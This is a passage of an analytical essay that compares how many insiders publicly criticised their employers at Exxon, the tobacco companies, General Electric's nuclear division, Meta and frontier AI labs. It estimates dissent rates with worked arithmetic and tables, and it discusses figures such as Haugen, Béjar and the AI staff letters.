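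Several of the projections came from outside researchers whose work Exxon's staff had reproduced, and the rest resembled what universities and government laboratories were finding, so these scores do not mean that Exxon had better science than everyone else. The company's managers knew roughly what any well-informed climate scientist knew, but in public they cast doubt on it. In 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told a conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before, when it was in fact warmer.

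Few people, if any, from Exxon's climate research programme appear to have publicly accused the company of misleading people before 2015. That September, InsideClimate News published internal documents about the research, and several former employees talked about it. One was Ed Garvey, who had worked on the tanker project. In 2019 he and Martin Hoffert, a physicist who had consulted for Exxon in the 1980s, testified to a House subcommittee. Hoffert said that Exxon had promoted doubts about climate change that its own scientists' research contradicted.

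Hoffert publicly criticised fossil fuels long before he publicly criticised the company. In 2002 he was the lead author of a well-known paper in *Science* that called for an enormous effort to develop energy sources that did not emit carbon dioxide. One of his co-authors worked for ExxonMobil. Roger Cohen, a former Exxon research manager, wrote in 1982 that scientists unanimously agreed that warming on the scale they expected would bring significant changes in the climate, but he later became a public sceptic about the danger.

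ExxonMobil denies hiding what it knew and says its scientists published their work openly. The scientists did publish a great deal, but their papers reached far fewer people than Raymond's speeches and the company's advertisements.

### Why so few spoke

Secrecy only partly explains why insiders stayed silent. Tobacco companies kept damaging research to small groups and sent much of it through lawyers, so most employees could not have exposed it. But the people who had done the research also said nothing. Secrecy doesn't explain the silence at Exxon either, because its scientists could have compared their published papers with the company's advertisements without disclosing any secrets. The General Electric engineers did something similar. Most of their complaints concerned problems the regulator already knew about, and they added an insider's judgement that these problems were unacceptable.

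Confidentiality contracts explain insiders' silence much better in the tobacco cases. DeNoble and Mele kept quiet for a decade and testified two weeks after Philip Morris released them from their agreements. The threat of a lawsuit even kept a television network from airing a story for a time. Wigand broke his agreement, but only after he had found lawyers to defend him and a state government that wanted his evidence. These contracts restrain whistleblowers more than warners, because someone who can make an argument without documents has less to fear from a promise to keep them secret. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement was broader because it covered opinions as well as secrets.

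People whose skills are useful in only one industry also have a strong reason to stay quiet. Minor's son said nobody in the nuclear industry would have hired his father, who was ready to become an electrician. In his letter, Minor accused the industry of appealing to employees' fears for their jobs. He and his colleagues resigned anyway. They were fortunate that activists, legislators and foreign governments soon wanted advice on reactor safety, and the three set up a consultancy to provide it. Gofman had a professorship waiting. Wigand had worked in tobacco for only four years, so he had other experience to fall back on, but he still lost a large part of his income.

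Pensions tie people to a company most tightly in the middle of their careers. Suppose an invented plan pays 1.5% of an employee's final salary for each year worked. An engineer who leaves at 44, after 20 years and on a salary of $30,000, would get

0.015 × 20 × $30,000 = $9,000 a year

The same engineer, staying until 65 and retiring on $60,000, would get

0.015 × 41 × $60,000 = $36,900 a year

The General Electric engineers were at about this stage when they resigned, so people sometimes speak out even when it could cost them pension money. Pensions are an even poorer explanation for the silence of retired people. Since 1974, American law has generally stopped employers from taking away a pension an employee has already earned, yet Exxon's retired scientists said little about the company until reporters came to them.

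For some of the Exxon researchers, timing probably mattered more than money. When Garvey left in 1983, the company was still paying for serious climate research and had not begun its public campaign to cast doubt on climate science, so he had no dispute to resign over. By the time the campaign began, he and many of his colleagues had been away from the work for years.

Many employees in all three industries also disagreed with the critics. When the National Council of Churches considered condemning plutonium fuel as morally indefensible in 1976, some of the protests came from people whom a staff member, quoted by Walker, called "good church people working in the industry". They were offended that anyone would call their work immoral. Minor was sure that others in the industry shared his concerns, and some may have. But outsiders cannot tell whether an employee is silent out of fear or because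 they believe that reactors are safe.

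## Former employees of social media companies

Social media companies resemble AI labs much more than reactor makers or cigarette companies do. Many of them are in or near San Francisco, they pay engineers partly in shares, and staff move between them and the labs. A programmer who fell out with Facebook could usually find another job quickly, which Gregory Minor could not count on when he left General Electric.

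Between 2017 and 2020, the best-known critics were people who had helped build these products and had come to regret it. They relied mostly on their own recollections. Later critics, most of whom had worked on safety, brought internal documents.

### The builders who had regrets

In November 2017, Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said the company had set out to take as much of people's time and attention as possible. Each like or comment gave them "a little dopamine hit", he said in remarks printed in Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, and the inventors understood this "consciously" and did it anyway. Parker left in 2005, before Facebook had a like button or a news feed, so his admission was partly about features that other people built.

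Justin Rosenstein and Leah Pearlman, who had helped create the like button, had talked to the Guardian a month earlier. *The Creators of Some of Technology's Most Addictive Features* (Morris, 2017) describes their concerns and those of James Williams, who had worked on Google's advertising business and partly blamed its methods for angrier politics. Morris calls them whistleblowers, but they were warners. He also quotes Roger McNamee, who compared Facebook and Google to "tobacco companies and drug dealers". McNamee had invested in both companies but was not an insider.

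Chamath Palihapitiya, who ran user growth at Facebook until 2011, told an audience at Stanford's business school that he felt "tremendous guilt" (Meyer, 2017, *Facebook Is ‘Ripping Apart’ Society, Former Executive Warns*). In a statement quoted by Rappler, Facebook replied that he had left more than six years earlier and that it had been "a very different company back then". Executives told him privately that they were disappointed (Dawn, 2017). Within days he retreated, writing that Facebook was "a force for good in the world" (Business Insider, *Former Facebook exec*). He was already very rich and had no job at Facebook to lose, so the disapproval of former colleagues may have been enough to make him retreat.

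Tristan Harris remained a critic for longer. In 2013, as a product manager at Google, he circulated a presentation asking colleagues to distract people less. Google made him its design ethicist, but he thought its products hardly changed, and he left around the end of 2015. In 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for less manipulative products, with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, the designer of infinite scroll. Rosenstein became a founding adviser. Harris and several other former insiders appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary. Facebook called the film sensationalist and complained that it included no current employees of the companies.

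Apple, Google and Facebook all introduced tools for limiting screen time in 2018. Facebook had also answered its critics on the science, arguing that social media could be good for people who used it actively, for instance by messaging friends, rather than passively scrolling (Reuters, *Facebook defends itself against critics of social media*, 2017). A month later it changed how it ranked posts, to favour those that would get people talking to each other. Frances Haugen's documents later described the effects of that change.

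### Sophie Zhang and the fake accounts

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook as a data scientist in 2018 to look for fake likes and comments. She found politicians using them too. In Honduras, someone who ran the president's page also controlled hundreds of pages disguised as personal profiles and used them to praise the president's posts. Facebook took nearly a year to remove the pages after Zhang reported them.

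Facebook fired Sophie Zhang in September 2020, citing poor performance. She turned down about $64,000 in severance pay because it came with a non-disparagement agreement, and wrote a long farewell memo that reached the press within days. The following April she gave the Guardian her evidence. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her account of its priorities and had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated inauthentic behavior. The number of takedowns doesn't really address her complaint that the company moved quickly only in cases that might cause bad publicity in rich countries.

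### What Haugen's documents showed

Haugen was a product manager who worked on political misinformation. Before leaving Facebook in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal material that any employee could read. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on it that September.

A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another, from March 2020, gave the figure as 32% of girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook said that reporters had left out this condition. The difference is large. If, to take an invented figure, 40% of teenage girls felt bad about their bodies, the share of all girls who blamed Instagram for making it worse would be

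0.40 × 0.32 ≈ 13%

Facebook also pointed out that the survey covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for 11 of them, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the other research involved only 40 teenagers. These are good objections to the headline, but 13% of girls would still be many people. The surveys recorded what teenagers thought Instagram was doing to them, which cannot establish whether it harmed or helped them.

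Other documents explained the 2018 change to the ranking of posts. Facebook gave each post a score based on the responses it expected. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for 30. A pleasant photograph with 100 likes would therefore score 100, while a provocative post with 10 likes and 10 long comments would score

(10 × 1) + (10 × 30) = 310

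People often write long comments because they are angry. Facebook's researchers reported that some European political parties had started posting more attacks because of the change. Staff suggested removing part of the formula, but according to an internal note from 2020, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to remove it widely if that would greatly reduce the activity the formula rewarded.

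Facebook replied that the change was meant to show people more from friends and family, and that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are strong evidence of what its staff told managers, but much weaker evidence that the formula made whole countries angrier, because its effect is hard to separate from everything else happening in politics.

The company also attacked Haugen's standing, saying she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. These points mattered less because her case relied on documents that other employees had written. Zuckerberg said it was "just not true" that Facebook put profit before safety. The company had already paused work on an Instagram for children under 13, and in November 2021 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation.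 Facebook, which had just renamed itself Meta, did not sue her.

### Arturo Béjar and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Arturo Béjar was more senior than Haugen. He was a director of engineering responsible for safety tools at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, and a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He returned partly because of how other users had treated his teenage daughter. In 2021 he helped run a survey of more than 200,000 users, in which about one in eight of those under 16 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. He emailed the results to Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified to the Senate, but Zuckerberg did not reply. Béjar went public two years later.

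His most useful criticism concerns Meta's safety features. Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder worked only for users who switched it on, and they could dismiss it with one tap. He compared the reminder to an airbag the driver has to turn on for every journey (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

Meta's lawyers replied that Bejar had averaged only three hours a week as a consultant and knew little about its safety work after 2015 (Luciano-Adams, *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial*, 2026). This objection is fair for his account of the company's later priorities, but it does not affect the survey. In August 2026 Meta also asked a judge to bar his testimony because he had used disappearing messages to talk to state lawyers (MLex, *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony*, 2026),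 but he testified anyway.

Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy, in 2017. She complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission before publishing a memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. She alleged that Facebook had developed censorship tools to win the Chinese government's permission to operate in China, and supplied internal documents about the plan. She also alleged that Facebook had offered advertisers ways to reach teenagers who felt worthless. Meta called the book a mix of old news and false accusations, said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and pointed out that it had given up its plans for China.

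Wynn-Williams had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left Meta. Days after her book, *Careless People*, was published, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller, though she could not discuss it in interviews. A British member of parliament later said that she faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta had gone to arbitration to enforce an agreement that was more than seven years old, whereas OpenAI had backed down over similar agreements within a week.

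### The researchers who testified in 2025

Six current and former Meta employees accused the company in September 2025 of suppressing research into harm to young people, according to a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blackburn. Two of them, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Savage, who led research on children's safety in virtual reality until 2023, said in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that Meta was "uninterested in listening to their users". Sattizahn had studied harm to users for six years, first on Facebook's Marketplace and later in virtual reality.

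*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), submitted to senators, states that 44% of users had reported some harm in virtual reality during the previous three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Among women, 23% reported verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men. Sattizahn said Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because it did not want the answers. In Germany, he said, the company told him to erase evidence that adults had demanded sex acts from children.

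Meta said the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022. It also said that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent. That requirement might explain the deletion in Germany, but it would not explain why the company dropped questions about adults' distress, if Sattizahn is right that it did.

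He said the restrictions began after Haugen's disclosures, when lawyers started reviewing research plans and reports, and managers closed internal groups where researchers had shared their findings. Yuan (2026) reports in *Meta whistleblower testifies in New Mexico trial over online harms to children* that a former employee gave a jury a similar account. If they are right, Haugen's leak informed the public but also led Meta to know less about the harm its products were doing, which gave later whistleblowers less to disclose.

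### What the courts made of the evidence

American juries began hearing the evidence in 2026. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from predators. A second phase of the trial brought the state's judgments against Meta to $942 million, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*.

A day after the first New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. It awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes this as the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. Béjar testified, as did Brian Boland, a former vice president who had helped build Facebook's advertising business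 and left in 2020. According to Clough's *Meta Doesn't Understand Its Own Algorithms, Ex-VP Testifies* (2026), Boland said that even Meta's experts did not understand how its algorithms worked. Both men agreed under cross-examination that Meta had not set out to hurt teenagers.

Meta argued that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the company appealed in July. The jury had to decide only whether the apps had probably been a substantial cause of one woman's problems, so its verdict does not settle the scientific argument about teenagers in general.

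A much larger case, brought by state attorneys general, came to trial in Oakland in August. Béjar was again a leading witness, but lawyers had also obtained documents from Meta itself. One passage shown to the jury reads, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The states could demand such documents without a whistleblower, so it is hard to say how much the insiders added by then. They probably contributed most earlier, when Haugen's files helped investigators work out what to ask for.

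Meta settled in the trial's second week without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge has approved the deal. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its big competitors adopt similar protections, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Under the terms listed in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. They will not see counts of likes, and can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised for them. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. The limits are on by default, as Béjar had wanted. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that some observers doubted such terms would have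 survived a constitutional challenge if a court or legislature had imposed them.

Lawmakers have followed the evidence less closely. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, and Britain was testing a similar ban by March 2026, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*. Age limits keep children away from the ranking formulas that Haugen exposed, but don't change the formulas for everyone else.

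### How many critics, and how late

This history includes 11 named critics who had worked at Facebook or Meta: Parker, Palihapitiya, Rosenstein, Pearlman, Zhang, Haugen, Béjar, Wynn-Williams, Boland, Savage and Sattizahn. A thorough search would find more, such as Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp who told people to delete Facebook in 2018. Fifty is a generous guess at the total. Meta had about 72,000 employees at the end of 2021:

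11 ÷ 72,000 ≈ 0.015%

50 ÷ 72,000 ≈ 0.07%

Even these rates are too high, because the 72,000 leaves out other former staff. Counting protests would raise them. In June 2020, hundreds of Facebook employees stopped work for a day because the company would not remove a post by President Donald Trump, but they were objecting only to that decision.

| Critic | Left the company | Spoke out | Gap in years |
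|---|---|---|---|
| Parker | 2005 | 2017 | 12 |
| Rosenstein | 2008 | 2017 | 9 |
| Palihapitiya | 2011 | 2017 | 6 |
| Wynn-Williams | 2017 | 2025 | 8 |
| Zhang | 2020 | 2021 | 1 |
| Haugen | 2021 | 2021 | 0 |
| Béjar | 2021 | 2023 | 2 |
| Sattizahn | 2024 | 2025 | 1 |

The safety staff spoke much sooner after leaving than the builders did, but nearly all of these critics spoke after the products had become part of daily life for a large share of the world. Facebook passed two billion monthly users in June 2017, a few months before Parker spoke. He said he had not really understood what would happen when a network grew to "a billion or 2 billion people". Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic over machines that nobody had built yet. The social media critics had the advantage of evidence that a court can examine, including surveys and injured people.

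Their aims also differed, in that hardly any of them thought social networks should not exist. Haugen wrote in a last message to colleagues that she loved Facebook and wanted to save it, and she told senators that a safer version was possible. Béjar wanted better defaults. Their main complaint was that companies paid by advertisers reward staff for keeping people on the site. Zoë Hitzig repeated that complaint when she left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

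Rosenstein makes a related argument about AI in *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong* (2026). He writes that social media companies all reasoned that a competitor would build whatever they did not, and that AI companies are caught in the same trap. He wants randomly chosen panels of citizens, advised by experts, to set binding limits on what AI companies build, but he does not ask the companies to stop.

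## Whether AI has more insider critics than other fields

Eleven well-known critics have come from Facebook and its parent company, Meta, which has a workforce of about 72,000. About 1,300 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. This difference doesn't show that AI insiders are much more rebellious, because the 11 accused their own company of harming people, while the 1,300 signed a letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The table below therefore gives the two best-known AI letters separate rows.

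| Field | Years | Critics | Workforce | Dissent rate | Most senior critic | Harm | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Szilard's petition) | 1945 | 70, in secret | 225 academic staff in Chicago; 485,000 on the whole project | 31%; 0.014% | Assistant director of the Chicago laboratory | Predicted | Publish surrender terms before any use |
| Missile defence (university pledge) | 1985–86 | 6,500, few of them insiders | Unknown | 57% of faculty in the top 20 physics departments | Nobel laureates | Predicted | Refuse the money |
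| Recombinant DNA (Berg letter) | 1974 | 11 | About 150 | About 7% | Heads of laboratories | Predicted | Pause some experiments |
| Mirror life | 2024 | 38, at least 3 of them insiders | A few laboratories | Unknown, probably high | Heads of laboratories | Predicted | Do not build it without proof of safety |
| Nuclear power (General Electric) | 1976 | 3 | 200–900 engineers | 0.3–1.5% | Managers | Mostly predicted | Fix the faults before running the plants |
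| Tobacco | 1994–96 | 7 | 40,000–50,000 | About 0.02% | Former heads of research | Done | None in common |
| Oil (Exxon) | 2015–19 | 2 | More than 150,000 | About 0.001% | Researchers | Done | None in common |
| Social media (Meta) | 2017–25 | 11, perhaps 50 | 72,000 | 0.015–0.07% | Former president | Done | Safer design |
| AI ("Right to Warn") | 2024 | 13, of whom 7 gave names | 5,100–6,600 | 0.2–0.3% | Researchers | Mostly predicted | Freedom to speak |
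| AI ("Pacing the Frontier") | 2026 | About 1,300 | 14,000–26,000 | 5–9% | Chief executive | Predicted | Tools for a slowdown |

Several of these workforce figures are rough. General Electric said only that it had hundreds of nuclear engineers, so its figure is given as a range of 200 to 900. The 150 scientists at the second Asilomar conference are used as a proxy for everyone who worked with recombinant DNA in 1974. The tobacco and Exxon figures include factory and refinery workers, who were unlikely to see the research, so both rates are lower than they would be among scientists alone.

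### How many people the labs employ

AI labs grow so fast that a headcount can be badly out of date within months. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. OpenAI had more than 1,700 by September 2024, according to The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024). Anthropic had about 940 at the end of 2024, according to its stock market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

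For Google DeepMind there is an indirect estimate. Nearly 200 of its staff signed a letter in May 2024 against selling its technology to armed forces, and TIME put them at some 5% of the workforce:

200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000

The "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each somewhere between their late 2023 and late 2024 sizes. Adding up the three labs gives a low total and a high one:

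770 + 300 + 4,000 = 5,070

1,700 + 940 + 4,000 = 6,640

The 13 signatories were therefore between

13 ÷ 6,640 ≈ 0.20%

and

13 ÷ 5,070 ≈ 0.26%

of the workforce. The rate falls by almost half if only the seven who gave their names count.

Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI, where the rate was between 0.6% and 1.4%. Seven of those 11 had already left, but the headcounts cover only current staff. OpenAI's growth also lowers the rate, since 80% of its 1,700 employees had joined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had less time to grow disillusioned. If all 11 had been among the 375 people who worked there in February 2023, they would have made up 2.9% of that group.

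The 2026 calculation starts from a count by Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, which Mowshowitz reproduces. On the evening of 28 July, Trask searched the letter's web page for each company's name and divided the results by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn:

| Lab | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
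| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

LinkedIn relies on what people write about themselves, and it suits some companies better than others. Anthropic's own filing gives 5,300 employees at the end of September, close to LinkedIn's number. OpenAI is another matter. Tetley (2026) reports that it had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, so it can hardly have had 10,473 in July. With the smaller numbers, OpenAI's rate is between

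350 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 4.4%

and

350 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 7.8%

Anthropic's staff were still the most likely to sign, but probably not by the factor of three that Trask's percentages suggest.

The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, or 5.0% of the LinkedIn total. The share rises to 9.4% with the lowest plausible workforce of 13,800, which counts 5,300 people at Anthropic, 4,500 at OpenAI and the 2024 estimate of 4,000 at Google DeepMind. The true rate is probably nearer 5%, because Google DeepMind has grown since 2024 and some signatories worked at Meta or at smaller companies that neither total includes.

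On these figures, the share of lab staff signing a warning rose at least 19-fold in two years. Some of that increase must reflect alarm. But the 2024 letter demanded concessions from the signatories' employers, while its 2026 successor asked the government for help. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the 2026 letter did not ask anyone to slow down now.

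Google's staff have been more willing to sign letters about military customers. In spring 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind objected to military contracts, while only one current employee signed "Right to Warn". Two years later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. That is three times as many as Trask found on "Pacing the Frontier", even though the Pentagon letter opposed something management wanted. The letter failed, and current and former employees told Fortune that they had much less influence than during the Project Maven protest of 2018.

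### The bomb and the missile shield

No AI letter has drawn signatures from nearly as large a share of staff as Szilard's petition, which 31% of Chicago's academic staff signed. The comparison favors the Chicago scientists, because nearly all of them knew what they were building and the laboratory had finished its most urgent work. AI companies' headcounts also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Even if technical staff made up half of the 13,800 to 26,259 people at the three labs and supplied every signature, 10% to 19% of them would have signed, well below Chicago's share.

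The missile defence pledge had about five times as many signatories as "Pacing the Frontier", and they made a greater commitment, since they had to refuse money. But most were professors with no job in missile defence. The equivalent today would be a pledge by university computer scientists never to work with OpenAI or Google.

A better match is the separate letter in which staff at government and industrial laboratories asked Congress to limit missile defence to exploratory research. It had 2,100 signatures, more than "Pacing the Frontier", and it too appealed to the government without asking anyone to resign. Some of the signatories had never worked on the programme, so the number of insiders could be above or below 1,300.

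The scientists' movement of 1945 and 1946 may have been larger than AI's as a share of those who understood the technology. Suppose that a third of the Federation of American Scientists' 3,000 members had worked on the bomb, and that the project had employed 5,000 scientists. Both numbers are guesses, but they would give

1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20%

and these people had joined a political organisation, not just added their names to a page.

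### Narrow and broad counts

A stricter test is to count only people who left and then publicly condemned the technology or the way their employer was building it. About 15 well-known former employees of frontier labs qualify between 2023 and 2026, from Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo to Jacob Coxon and David Robinson. There are surely others with smaller audiences. Fifty would be a generous guess, as it was for Facebook. The rate is then between

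15 ÷ 26,259 ≈ 0.06%

and

50 ÷ 13,800 ≈ 0.36%

| Group | Left and publicly condemned it | Signed or made any warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago bomb scientists, 1945 | None before Hiroshima | 31% |
| Frontier labs, 2023–26 | 0.06–0.36% | 5–9% |
| General Electric nuclear engineers, 1976 | 0.3–1.5% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Facebook and Meta, 2017–25 | 0.015–0.07% | Under 2%, counting the 2020 walkout |
| Tobacco companies, 1994–96 | About 0.02% | About 0.02% |

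The Chicago scientists fall from first place to last under the narrower definition, because secrecy laws prevented them from condemning anything in public. General Electric's engineers move into first. The AI labs rank second under both definitions, and their rate under the narrower one is roughly four or five times Facebook's.

General Electric's lead is fragile, because it comes from picking out the one company where three friends resigned on the same day. More than 32,000 people signed the American Nuclear Society's statement in favour of nuclear and coal power, and six insiders had become prominent critics of nuclear power or its regulation by 1976: the three engineers, Robert Pollard, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin. Against a profession of that size, their rate is

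6 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 0.02%

which puts the AI labs first. The same caution applies to the AI figures, since OpenAI alone in 2024 looks much more rebellious than the three labs together.

Kate Adamala and John Glass stopped working on mirror life and urged others not to pursue it, but they never left their institutions, so the case does not fit the narrow definition. If "left" means leaving the research, this tiny field probably has a higher rate of insider critics than any other case here.

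The narrow count also misses much of the criticism from AI labs. Zeteo listed nine researchers, including Coxon, who gave warnings within 72 hours of his resignation. Six of them still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Counting only people who had left would exclude all six, including Evan Hubinger, who gave one of the starkest estimates of the chance of human extinction.

### Counting the people who left

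Journalists and former employees have published a few tallies of departures, and each measures something different. Lichtenberg counted at least five prominent episodes since 2023 in which lab staff left over safety or issued a joint warning, the latest being Coxon's resignation. He chose the episodes he considered notable, and counted Hinton's exit and a letter with more than 1,100 signatures as one episode each. He included Ilya Sutskever, who criticised nobody when he left OpenAI, but omitted the "Right to Warn" letter.

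*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) relied on Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left. Kokotajlo knew the researchers, but he was also one of the company's leading critics, and someone else might count different people as "safety staff".

A more systematic tally gives nearly the opposite impression. Live Data, a company that tracks careers through public profiles, followed the 702 people who signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return to OpenAI. Sherwood News reports that 41 had gone by September 2024:

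41 ÷ 702 ≈ 6%

That is low for ten months at a technology company. The true number may be higher, because public profiles miss people who have not updated them. The sample also leaves out anyone who refused to sign, which skews it towards employees who had just backed Altman. Both tallies could still be right, since a few dozen resignations are enough to empty a safety team while hardly changing a company of 1,700.

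Most people who leave say nothing critical in public. By September 2024, about eight former OpenAI employees were well known as critics. Even if all eight had been among the 41 leavers in Live Data's figures, about four in five of the 41 would have left without public criticism, and at least one of the eight, Jacob Hilton, had left before the letter existed. OpenAI's exit agreement may explain some of the silence before May 2024, but many people kept leaving without complaint afterwards. At xAI, at least half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, and none had become known for warning about the technology.

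Others left one lab to build the same technology at another. Jan Leike and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, whose stated purpose is to build a machine smarter than people. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic four months before he resigned. Joining a rival can be a sincere protest, since Leike evidently thought Anthropic would take more care. But the protest is against one employer, and it would be a mistake to count it as a rejection of AI development as a whole.

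### Insiders who disagree

The most prominent insider on the other side is Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for over a decade and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but LeCun did not. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that today's language models do not really understand the physical world and cannot plan properly, and that engineers will be able to build safe goals into whatever replaces them.

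LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He had become sharply critical of the industry's reliance on language models, but he thought they were a dead end, not a danger. Someone searching for senior people who left big AI companies and spoke harshly about the industry could easily mistake him for a critic warning that AI is dangerous.

LeCun's disagreement weakens the inference from "many insiders are afraid" to "the people who know the technology best agree that it is dangerous", though it does not reduce the number of critics. The critics of nuclear power faced a similar problem when far more of their colleagues signed a statement supporting it. Insiders who share LeCun's view have never organised a comparable letter, so nobody knows how many employees agree with him. The roughly 91% to 95% who did not sign "Pacing the Frontier" may disagree with it, be nervous about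 signing, or never have got round to it.

Even the signatories disagree among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. It therefore makes little sense to count Sawyer and Coxon as equal dissenters.

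### Number and rate

AI probably does not have more insider critics than any other technology if every signatory counts as a critic. The missile defence laboratories produced a longer list of signatories than AI has, and the postwar atomic scientists may have produced one of similar size. AI probably has the most people who quit and then condemned the work in public, though a thorough search might find as many former Facebook employees who did the same.

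AI's rate of insider critics is exceptional among commercial industries. At Meta, the tobacco companies and Exxon, at most a few in every ten thousand employees were critics, and General Electric's higher figure depends on counting only one group of engineers. The only comparable groups were scientists outside ordinary companies. The Chicago physicists signed at several times the AI rate, and the biologists who asked for limits on their own research included many of the leading people in very small fields.

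Removing executives barely changes the AI figures. If 50 of the 1,300 signatories were senior managers, the rest would still be 4.8% of the LinkedIn total, and none of the well-known people who left was running a lab. A marketing campaign by chief executives therefore cannot explain the number of critics, although the executives' approval probably made it easier for others to sign.

### Seniority

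The case that AI is unprecedented is much stronger when it rests on the seniority of its critics. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Ghaffary reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly. Paul Christiano issued his warning about losing control of AI in the week he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In June 2026 the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked the major labs to consider a coordinated pause, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

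No tobacco, oil or social media chief executive did anything like this. At some of their companies, staff were more worried in private than the company admitted in public, as at Brown & Williamson over nicotine. At the AI labs, executives and their critics often give similar estimates of the danger but disagree about whether to keep developing AI.

Government programmes come closer to a precedent. In November 1949 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and two of the other four commissioners secretly advised President Truman against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which their agency would have to make. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear fleet, openly told Congress in January 1982 that he would like to sink all of his nuclear ships and that he expected humanity to destroy itself. By then he had spent more than 30 years building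 the ships, and the Navy was forcing him to retire.

Biology also had leaders who shared the fear. Paul Berg and Adamala ran their own laboratories, and they stopped the experiments that frightened them. AI seems to be the first field in which serving executives at several competing companies say publicly that their product might kill everyone while they continue to develop it.

### Content

Like AI's critics, dissenters in other fields predicted harm. The Chicago scientists foresaw an arms race, and General Electric's engineers expected a serious accident. Other people could investigate at least some of their reasoning before anything went wrong. Inspectors could look for cracked pipes, for instance. AI critics can point to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but inferring a risk of human extinction from those incidents requires assumptions about how systems that do not exist yet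 will behave.

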